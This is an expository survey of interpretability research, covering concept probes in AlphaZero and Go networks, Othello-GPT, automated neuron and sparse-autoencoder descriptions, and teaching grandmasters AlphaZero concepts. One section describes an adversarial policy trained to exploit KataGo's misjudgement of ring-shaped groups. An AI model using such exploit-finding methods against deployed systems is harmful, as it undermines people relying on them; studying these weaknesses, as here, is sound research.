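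A score may fade for at least two reasons. The network may have stopped computing the concept, or it may have developed its own version, which no longer matches the formula that Stockfish's programmers wrote. The largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's overall score suggest the second explanation in at least one case. In 12 of the most extreme errors, the probe rated the position as better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. The formula doesn't need to account for this because Stockfish's search continues until exchanges are over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so McGrath and colleagues suggest that its network has to account for the rest. If they are right, the network's concept is something like "how good the position will be once this exchange is finished", which can be put into words even though it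 wasn't on the list of concepts.

The researchers then asked which concepts help to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation. They used the formula

predicted evaluation = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b),

where each c is the value of a concept, b is a constant and tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. When the only concepts were the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights settled after 128,000 steps close to the piece values that beginners learn.

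Of six broader Stockfish concepts, material and space had measurable weights by 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility gained weight after 8,000 steps but became important only from about 32,000. The sixth concept, imbalance, which scores particular combinations of pieces, had little weight in the end. Probes could detect it in early layers but not in the last one. The weights show which concepts help predict the evaluation, but even concepts with large weights may still leave much of it unpredicted. When concepts tend to occur together, the weight of one can also partly reflect the effect of another.

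Kramnik's judgement provides a check that doesn't depend on probes. Before seeing the other results, he studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version from 16,000 training steps had a crude grasp of material and the version from 32,000 a solid one. He saw king safety as the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, and thought the version from 128,000 was much better at telling which attacks would succeed. The weights grew in the same order. But he described the play in human terms, so he could not have reported an improvement he had no words for.

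Most scores stop rising halfway through the network, so the later layers must be choosing moves or computing things outside the list of concepts. McGrath and colleagues also used a method that splits activations into recurring patterns without using a list. They could interpret some of the patterns, but most of those in later layers remain unexplained. Networks from different training runs also favored different moves. In one well-known opening position, two of four networks gave about 90% of the probability to one reply, while the other two gave nearly as much to another that experts consider equally good. Some of what a network has learned may therefore be specific to that network and reflect nothing general about chess.

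### What a probe score means

A good score shows that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the concept. In chess, the position already determines the value of every function in the study, so no layer can hold more information about king safety than the board does. The layers change how easy that information is to extract. The restriction to weighted sums is essential because a powerful enough probe could calculate king safety from the raw board and would then find it everywhere.

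The same score can also mean different things for different concepts. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing it with a floor, which is how well simple facts about the input already predict the concept, and a ceiling, which is how well anyone could predict it from the full input:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe that scores 0.6 has recovered a quarter of what the simple facts left unexplained if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, but five sixths if the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.7.

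Even the highest possible score would not show that the network uses the information. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) summarises a study of a program for the board game Hex, which found that the program's activations encoded which locations no longer mattered strategically. The program still played moves there, so it is unclear whether the encoding matches what a human player means by calling a location "dead".

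A probe also cannot rule out other concepts in the activation. A probe for king safety would get the same score whether the rest of the activation held nothing of interest or dozens of concepts that no player has named. For this reason, other researchers later tried to extract new concepts from AlphaZero directly.

### Terms from Go commentary

McGrath and colleagues could test only concepts that someone could program. The Alignment Forum post *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* welcomes the study but doubts that the approach will extend to fuzzier subjects, where nobody can write reliable formulas. Go has many fuzzy terms, such as "sente", roughly the initiative, which is harder to define than "atari", a threat to capture stones on the next move.

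Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, defined Go terms by how players use them. They collected 9,524 games that volunteers had annotated for weaker players, with about 458,000 comments. For each position, they recorded which of 30 common Go terms appeared in the comment, then trained linear probes to predict these terms from the activations of two Go networks. One network had learned by imitating human games. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by reinforcement, like AlphaGo's successors, and had won all 20 of its games against top professionals.

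The metric is the area under the curve (AUC), which is how often the probe gives a higher score to a position whose comment contains the word than to one whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Word | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| fuseki | the opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| ko | a repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
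| eye | an empty space surrounded by one side's stones | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| me | another word for eye | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Go terms were more predictable than ordinary words overall. The low score for "eye" is weak evidence that the networks lack the concept, since a group's survival often depends on its eyes and commentators rarely mention an eye that both players can see. "Me" has the further problem of being an English pronoun. Tomlin and colleagues also wrote simple rules to detect four patterns on the board, including eyes, and probes for these patterns averaged 0.96 and 0.98.

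High scores also need careful interpretation. A probe could do well on "fuseki" just by detecting that the board is nearly empty. The ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most Go terms, probably because it tends to appear alongside certain ones. Across words, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97, although the networks differ in design and training. This suggests that the scores depend heavily on how consistently people use each word.

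The researchers also found that probes detected the simple patterns best in early layers and the commentators' words best in later ones. They take this as a sign that the networks build up abstractions similar to the players'. That is plausible, but the probes show only that the words correlate with something in the later layers, not what that something is.

### The wrong words for an Othello board

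A probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong words. A clear example is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The model was trained only to predict legal next moves, from data that didn't state the rules or mention a board.

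*Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested whether the model represented the board anyway, by training probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes never exceeded about 75% accuracy, compared with 62% for always guessing each square's most likely state. More complex, non-linear probes reached almost 99%, so the information was present, but apparently encoded non-linearly. Someone who had run only the linear probes might have concluded that the model did not represent the board, or represented it in a way that human terms could not describe.

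Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same contrast and attributed it to the fact that a player only needs to know which discs are hers and which are her opponent's to tell which moves are legal.

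A little algebra shows why the old labels failed. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. If +1 stands for black, then

colour = m × t.

A weighted sum can add m and t but cannot multiply them. The direction for "mine" corresponds to black on half the turns and white on the other half, so it does not indicate colour over the whole game.

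The linear probes for black and white were probably detecting little more than whether a square held a disc. By a rough count, about 47% of the squares are empty, averaged over a game. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on 47% + 53%/2 ≈ 73.5% of squares, close to the 75% that the linear probes achieved.

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions, which the probes alone could not show. In 1,000 positions, they shifted the activations along the direction for "mine" or "yours" at one square, as if the disc there belonged to the other player, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.7 errors without the shift and 0.10 with it. So "mine" and "yours" meet Freiesleben's condition that altering a representation should change its role in the predictions.

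In the second half of the game, however, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes the relabelled board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has simpler shortcuts for nearly full boards. In 2026, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* found that the model combines square and owner in a way that is shared across squares, whereas separate probes for each square treat "mine on D3" and "mine on E3" as unrelated.

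Othello was also an easy case. With only two players and two colours, there were few other labels to try, and a program could supply the right answer for every square. A researcher whose probe fails on a concept behind something like move 37 has no such list of alternatives. Still, the Othello result shows that a failed probe is evidence only about the words the researcher chose, and that other words, just as ordinary, may be the right ones. The chess study avoided this problem, at least for concepts such as the bishop pair, by defining them for the side to move.

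### When "alive" means something else

The opposite error is to accept a familiar word because it fits nearly everywhere. In Go, a group of stones is "alive" if the opponent cannot capture it, and strong programs judge this extremely well in normal play. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found an exception in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent to find KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although human amateurs could beat this opponent.

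The weakness was that KataGo treated large groups of stones forming a ring as safe when they were in serious danger, a mistake that a person would avoid. For most of a typical game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before losing the group.

A probe for "alive" trained on ordinary games would probably have scored very well despite being badly wrong about rings of this kind, because they are too rare to affect the result. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25 and then differed sharply in a few places at layer 26. This shows where the network starts to treat the two rings differently, but not what concept it has in place of "alive".

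KataGo's mistake looks more like the result of a different rule that usually gives the same answers as the human concept than like an occasional slip in applying that concept, as when Freiesleben's child can add but gets negative numbers wrong. Training has not reliably removed the mistake. When KataGo's developers added some ring positions to its training, the original attack almost stopped working, but the attacking program, after further training of its own, won 47% of its games against the improved version at one superhuman setting. People have also used the weakness to beat several other Go programs.

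The distinction matters little to someone relying on the label, since "alive" predicts the wrong behaviour in these positions either way. The exception is easy to describe in words once someone has found it. Go enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

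## Explanations written by language models and how they were tested, 2023 to 2026

A label such as "alive" can go unchallenged for years if nobody tests it on unusual positions. With language models, there are also far too many features for people to label by hand. Ronge and colleagues note that Anthropic's largest sparse autoencoder for a 2024 model had around 34 million. Since 2023, researchers have therefore used one language model to describe the parts of another, and have had to automate most of the checking too.

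### Explain, simulate, score

The standard procedure comes from *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. One language model, the explainer, reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short description, such as "references to coffee". Another model, the simulator, gets this description and some passages without the neuron's activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the real activations a:

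r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²),

where ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the predictions are no help.

Here is an invented example for the description "references to coffee":

| Token | She | drank | an | espresso | in | Vienna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

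Both rows average 2, and the score is 68/√(62 × 80) ≈ 0.97. The simulator missed "Vienna" entirely, but this barely lowered the score because the peak at "espresso" accounts for most of the sum. So a description can score very well and still leave out a neuron's weak activations.

Even by this lenient measure, most early descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI's team described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and just over 1,000 of the descriptions, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. Cammarata puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the team's most generous measure. In the same year as OpenAI's study, Anthropic had a person rate the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Shone and Dunlap list the poor fit of automated descriptions among the reasons researchers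 moved away from neurons. Many of them turned to SAE features, which they labelled in much the same way.

### Stricter tests

A description may fit a neuron's behavior on the texts given to the explainer better than its behavior on other texts. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons in BERT, an earlier language model. The sentences that most activated a neuron could show one clear pattern in one collection of texts and a different pattern in another. An explainer given only one collection will describe the pattern in that collection, and if the test passages come from the same collection, the description can score well even if it fails on other texts.

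Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treated a description as a claim that the neuron fires on everything of a certain kind and on nothing else. Such a claim can fail in two ways, which two standard measures capture:

precision = share of the neuron's firings that fit the description

recall = share of the inputs fitting the description on which the neuron fires.

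Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL in two ways. First, they measured the precision and recall of each neuron as a detector of the concept in its description. A neuron that fires on every mention of coffee and every mention of tea, for example, has perfect recall for "coffee" but poor precision. Second, they changed neurons' activations to see whether the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions. Even the descriptions with the highest scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

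Descriptions can also look convincing when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The then-standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made very many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Probes, SAEs and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

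One possible reason is that text is highly structured, and some of that structure survives even random processing. The word "coffee" produces a distinctive activation in an untrained network too, so an SAE could find a feature for it there. The label "coffee" would be accurate but would not show anything about what the network learned in training. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. A random network is an obvious first alternative.

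### Features that almost stand for a letter

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, tested descriptions on a concept with no borderline cases, the first letter of a word. They used Gemma 2, a small open language model whose vocabulary has 168,964 tokens that consist only of English letters. They showed the model each of these tokens after two examples of the form "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded the activation at the token. They then searched 36 SAEs of various sizes and types for features corresponding to each of the 26 letters, which makes 936 pairs of SAE and letter.

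For each pair, they chose the most specific feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with the letter. They counted it as a match if at least 70% of the tokens it fired on began with that letter. Only 5% of the pairs had a match. In the most common case, 55% of the pairs, the feature fired on a median of 97% of the letter's tokens, but it fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as begin with the letter. Only about 36% of the tokens it fired on therefore fit the label (0.97/2.7 ≈ 0.36). In most of the other pairs, the feature also covered at least one other letter.

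A reader of the strongest examples could easily miss this. On average, about 6,500 tokens in this vocabulary begin with each letter. Suppose that b is an average letter, and that its feature fires on 6,300 tokens that begin with b and 11,250 that don't. If the activations are strongest on words that begin with b, someone who reads the top 20 examples will see only those words and describe the feature as "words starting with b".

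A test that starts from this label would seem to confirm it, because the feature fires on 97% of the words that begin with b and only 7% of the words that don't. The second percentage is low because some 162,500 words don't begin with b. To find the mistake, a researcher has to sample from all the tokens that activate the feature, including those that activate it weakly. Nearly two thirds of the tokens in that sample will not begin with b.

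Something similar happened to the descriptions that a language model wrote in the study. Claude Haiku 5.5 saw 30 tokens that activated a feature and 30 that didn't, and wrote a rule of at most 20 words. Its rule for the b feature scored 0.93 on a selected sample of new tokens. On the whole vocabulary, it reached only 0.55 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

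The extra tokens followed a pattern. Each letter's feature fired on between 25% and 90% of the tokens with the letter in second place, but on only 3% to 27% of those with it in neither of the first two places. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the features stand for something like "the letter near the start". That phrase is also only approximate, since two of the extra tokens for b were "getBean" and "listBox", where b comes fourth or fifth but begins the second of two joined words. None of the simple descriptions the team tried, such as "contains the letter", scored above an F1 of about 0.65 on the whole vocabulary.

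A linear probe on the same activations identified the first letter correctly 95.8% of the time, so the language model represented this information much more cleanly than the SAEs did. English has a phrase for the concept, but the SAEs seldom learned a feature for it. In this case, at least, the poor fit comes from how the SAEs divided up the activations.

Explainers also rarely decline to give a rule. In a random sample of features from these SAEs, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a rule for 79%, although it could have answered "no clear pattern". Only 26% of the features had a rule that passed the test on new tokens. To pass, a rule needed 75% accuracy, averaged over tokens that activated the feature and tokens that didn't. Guessing would give 50%.

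### Whether a feature means anything alone

Some features make more sense when researchers consider them together. SAE training rewards using few features at a time, and this can leave odd gaps in what a feature covers. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the example of an SAE that has a separate feature for the name Lily. Its feature for women's names can then skip Lily, so that only one of the two has to fire. The label "women's names" is now slightly wrong, and the correct one, "women's names that aren't Lily", seems bizarre to anyone who doesn't know about the Lily feature. Researchers call this absorption. In one SAE from the letter study, the main feature for s missed 682 tokens that begin with s, and a feature for "st" fired on 306 of them.

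Grindrod uses cases like this to argue that SAE features are not basic units from which a language model builds the meanings of words. Features can be combined to rebuild an activation, but that does not prove they are parts of the activation's meaning. If someone printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut every sheet into ten columns, the same strips would recur in many words. The person could reassemble the words from these strips even though the strips have no meaning.

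The features that activate on a word are often a strange set of parts. In a small language model, four features account for nearly all the activation at "growing" in the *Moby Dick* line "Whenever I find myself growing grim". One responds to forms of "grow" and contributes most of the meaning. The others respond to words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and certain verbs connected with the body. Grindrod concludes that features are better seen as units on a par with words, which get their meaning from their place in a network of similarities.

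This is a form of holism, the view that expressions get their meanings partly from their relations to one another. If holism is right, a list of separate labels will always leave something out, much as Räz suspected of concepts that compete for room. The labels can still be useful, just as a dictionary entry for "salt" helps even though, on a holist view, the word's meaning depends on other words. The more practical question is how much meaning a label loses when read alone.

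Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs of features that fired together at least five times as often as chance would predict, and asked Claude Haiku 5.5 for a rule describing the tokens that activated both. The rule fit well, with an F1 above 0.7, for 31% of the pairs. In one pair, one feature responded to names such as Hadrian and Pompeii, and the other to words such as "archaic" and "vintage". Words about ancient times, such as "fossil" and "antiquity", activated both. A few overlaps were harder to predict from the features' labels. For example, a feature for forms of "add" and one for verbs of sorting both responded to verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete". Rules for the tokens that activated one feature but not the other did no better than chance.

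Features also affect each other when researchers change them. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference*, describe an activation x as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength z. If D is the table of directions and each direction has length 1, then

x = Dz, and reading the strengths back gives DᵀDz.

The table DᵀD has 1s on its diagonal, and its other entries show how much each pair of directions overlaps. With an overlap of 0.3, raising one feature by 10 also raises the reading for the other by 3. If the feature for "coffee" overlaps with another feature in this way, a researcher who amplifies it also amplifies the other.

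Miller and colleagues also trained an SAE with a penalty on these overlaps, then adapted a small language model to work with it. When they replaced the feature for the name Mike with one for the prefix "aqua", the model treated a problem about Mike's letters as one about Aquaman's and still got the right answer, 624 pages. The penalty did not make the model worse at a standard set of math problems. At least some of the dependence between features therefore comes from how researchers train SAEs and models, and is not a necessary property of meaning. But because Miller and colleagues changed the language model too, their result does not show that they could have separated the original model's features this cleanly.

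### Three causes of a poor score

A description may score badly because the researcher chose the wrong unit, because the explainer was too weak to find the right words, or because no short description fits. Only the last would be a limit of language, and researchers can't tell from the score alone which reason applies.

Changing the unit while keeping the explainer the same can show that a poor explanation was due to the unit. For example, in the letter study, a different direction in the same activations matched the first letter very well. In the AlexNet experiment, rotation made units much harder to label without any loss of information.

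Having a different explainer describe the same unit can show that a poor label came from the explainer. The automatic label for one of the "growing" features was "words describing physical actions and states involving force or effort". Grindrod read the feature's strongest examples, including "his knees flexed" and "eyes fluttered shut", and found that it responds to verbs that go with parts of the body. The automatic label fits the second example poorly, because fluttering eyelids take little force or effort. The first explainer failed to find the better description, which is just as short.

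No comparable experiment shows that words cannot express a network's concepts. Researchers can only try better units and better explainers and see what remains unexplained. Any such conclusion is therefore provisional, and improvements in both units and explainers between 2023 and 2026 have removed some of the evidence for it.

### The reappraisal of neurons in late 2026

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% had two related functions, and about 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

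The new figure is hard to compare with the 1.7% from 2023, though it looks like a complete reversal, because the two come from different models and the new one depends on judgements about what counts as one job. Cammarata says it also changes with how many weak activations the audit includes, and warns against treating it as precise. A direct comparison would apply the explainers of 2026 to the neurons of GPT-2 XL. If the scores rose sharply, that would mean the 2023 result was largely due to the explainers used then.

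Some of Cammarata's examples point to weak explainers. One neuron responds to the Titanic, and an automated tool reported that it also had unrelated jobs. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the text before each activation. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron's history connects its final set of examples, which otherwise seem arbitrary.

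The most famous example of a neuron that seems to mix unrelated concepts responds to both cats and cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now says the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, it detects a single concept that English can name.

This kind of reasoning is risky because an inventive reader can find a connection between almost any two things. "It started with the letters 'iy'" explains how "diy" and "do it yourself" came to share a neuron, but it would not have helped anyone predict the second phrase from the first. A claim that a neuron has a single function is much more convincing if someone else can use the description to predict how the neuron will respond to new text.

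Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, ran tests of this kind on a related Qwen model. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description, which a judge model used to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, but random text is an easy comparison. The label "words starting with b" would also have done well on random words, although it fit only a third of what activated the feature.

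Their other tests are more demanding. They switched a neuron off, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. The simulated values undid 73% of the damage that this method could undo. This figure measures how much the description's errors affect the model's predictions, which a correlation does not. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions of a few superficial examples would probably not have made this possible.

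The test with simulated values covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that these matter most, and report that neurons have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their range. They also find that stronger activations are easier to describe precisely. So the part of a neuron's behaviour that people can describe seems to be largely the part the model relies on. Weak activations remain hard to describe, and they may matter in rare situations even if they hardly affect average performance.

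Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron can still contribute different concepts on different occasions, like the one that adds "John" for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel. A single description of that neuron has to list both, though one is usually enough to explain what it is doing in a particular sentence.

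They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact. So no single neuron's description contains the fact, but someone who read all the descriptions could probably tell what it was about.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether this knowledge is useful by choosing neurons to detect harmful text. They based their choices on the passages that activated each neuron, its automated description and what it added to the output. The chosen neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The descriptions were evidently good enough to find relevant neurons among a very large number. The neurons may have done worse than classifiers because of the descriptions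 or because of the limits of individual neurons, and the comparison doesn't show which.

### What the sceptics dispute

The news report on the essay also quotes two critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because someone could correctly label nearly every part of an engine without knowing how the engine works.

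The number of neurons needed is also daunting. inneratom-ai estimated it at about 286,000 per token in the largest Gemma 3 model. They also question whether neurons in some models are as selective as they look. The Qwen model in Goodfire's tests routes tokens to sub-networks, so the neurons in each one process only tokens that the model has already sorted. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, in two other models of this type, the neurons looked almost as selective, which means that much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. They had not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model or finished a labelling study meant to test the 90% estimate.

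Older evidence also counts against using neurons to explain networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, and found that explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand. Cammarata would presumably reply that AlexNet is an old design. When Cammarata retrained another early image network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. If that result holds more widely, whether neurons are the right unit depends on the network, and a poor score on an old network is weak evidence about newer ones.

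testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises an objection that better architecture does not answer. Researchers took up this work partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike those in training. Descriptions that predict neurons well on ordinary text may not hold there, just as Bolukbasi's descriptions changed from one collection of texts to another.

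The late 2026 results nevertheless make it harder to argue from low scores that words cannot describe what a neuron responds to. Better explainers can find short descriptions for many neurons that seemed incoherent. The best remaining candidates for something words cannot describe are the weak activations and the 2% to 4% of poles that Cammarata's audits did not explain. In a network with a million neurons, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. A better explainer may be able to describe some of them, but nobody yet knows how many.

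## Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's own concepts by example, 2023 to 2025

People often teach concepts without defining them. Chess coaches, for example, give students puzzles on a theme, such as sacrificing a piece, and the students learn the idea by solving them. This could also work for a machine concept that nobody can describe, if researchers can find the concept in the network and situations that illustrate it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach AlphaZero's concepts this way to four of the best chess players in the world. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, followed in 2025.

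### Finding a direction behind AlphaZero's choices

Earlier researchers had probed AlphaZero for concepts that players already had. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that players lacked, so they could not start from a list of known ones. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that the network represents each concept as a direction in its activations, and accept that they may miss concepts it represents differently.

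The method starts from AlphaZero's search, which explores many possible continuations of a position and selects one. The search also produces inferior lines, which it rates lower or explores less. If there is a reason the search selected one line, something in AlphaZero's activations should be stronger along that line than along the inferior ones.

Let z⁺ₜ be the activation at one layer after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of an inferior line. The concept vector v is the list of weights that solves this problem:

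minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …

such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T.

Here v · z is the sum of the activation's numbers weighted by v, and T is the length of the line. As with the sparse probes, keeping the total size of the weights small pushes most of them to zero. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on one that is only better than its neighbours. As printed, the constraint also allows v to be all zeros, since 0 ≥ 0, so the actual calculation presumably requires a minimum gap between the two sides.

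Suppose an activation has three numbers, (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (3, 1, 1) on the inferior one, and the preferred line's weighted sum must be at least 1 higher. The weights (0, 0.25, 0) give sums of 1.25 and 0.25, and the weights (−1, 0, 0) give −2 and −3, so both sets meet the requirement. The method picks the first set because its total size is 0.25 rather than 1. That set relies on the number that differs most between the lines. A real activation in the two layers the researchers searched has 16,384 numbers.

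One pair of lines leaves many possible directions. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down by adding inferior lines that branch off from the preferred one at later moves, each with its own constraints. Sometimes AlphaZero seems to choose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, and the inequality is then reversed. The researchers ignored pairs in which the search rated both lines about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

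To decide which layers to search, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered for each set. AlphaZero's games covered about 5% more directions in layer 19, at the end of the network's main part (8,269 against 7,857), and about 3% more in layer 23, which helps to choose the move. This is thin evidence of new ideas, because an extra direction may not match any idea a player would recognize, but it was a reasonable way to choose where to look.

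They also restricted the search to positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the other. Concepts that explain these disagreements should be ones AlphaZero learned late, and therefore probably complex.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

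Many of the directions found this way are useless for teaching because they fit only one position or correspond to ideas that players already know. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept was teachable and whether it was new.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers searched for other positions in which the same v satisfied the constraints, which they called prototypes. As the student, they used the latest version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, so it could play chess but apparently had not learned the concept. They trained it on some of the prototypes to match the final version's move probabilities, then measured how often the two versions chose the same move in the remaining prototypes.

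A weak player may improve by studying any of a strong player's moves, so another copy of the student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control, and it improved much less than the copy trained on a concept's prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, some students matched, on that concept's positions, versions of AlphaZero with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

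However, students trained on prototypes also did better than students trained on random positions when both were tested on random positions. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the prototypes being more instructive in general, and not from the concept they share.

The novelty test measures how well a concept vector can be rebuilt from directions typical of human games and from directions typical of AlphaZero's games. If h₁, h₂, … are the main directions in the activations for human games and a₁, a₂, … those for AlphaZero's games, then

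novelty = min |v − (β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ)|² − min |v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γₖaₖ)|².

Each minimum is the error that remains after choosing the best coefficients β or γ. If the human directions leave an error of 0.5 and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, the novelty is 0.2. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions left the smaller error for every number of directions k they tried. This removed another 27.1%, so only 17 or 18 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

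The novelty test is somewhat biased towards finding novelty, because the concept vectors came from AlphaZero's games. It also compares directions in one network, not ideas. Players may know an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty to humans is partly subjective, and say they chose a numerical test to avoid judging novelty from descriptions.

### Four grandmasters and no definitions

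According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, the four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. At the time of publication, all four were current or former holders of some kind of world title. The journal version gives their scores without names.

The study had three phases. Each player first tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. The player then studied the same puzzles alongside the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, the player tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last phase and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

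| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players received only positions and moves, with no name or definition for any concept and no indication of which concept a puzzle illustrated. Schut and colleagues chose this method because it was simple and did not depend on a written explanation, which might have been wrong. If the players did learn a concept, they learned it without anyone having put it into words.

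### The ideas in the puzzles

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre of the board. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where it attacked a knight and provoked Black into chasing it away with a pawn. The bishop then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The position was the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn was one square further forward.

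This seemingly tiny gain determines whether a later queen sacrifice works in one continuation. White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, or 9 points for 6 by the usual piece values. With the pawn on its new square, Black's king is vulnerable and White stands better, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is on its old square.

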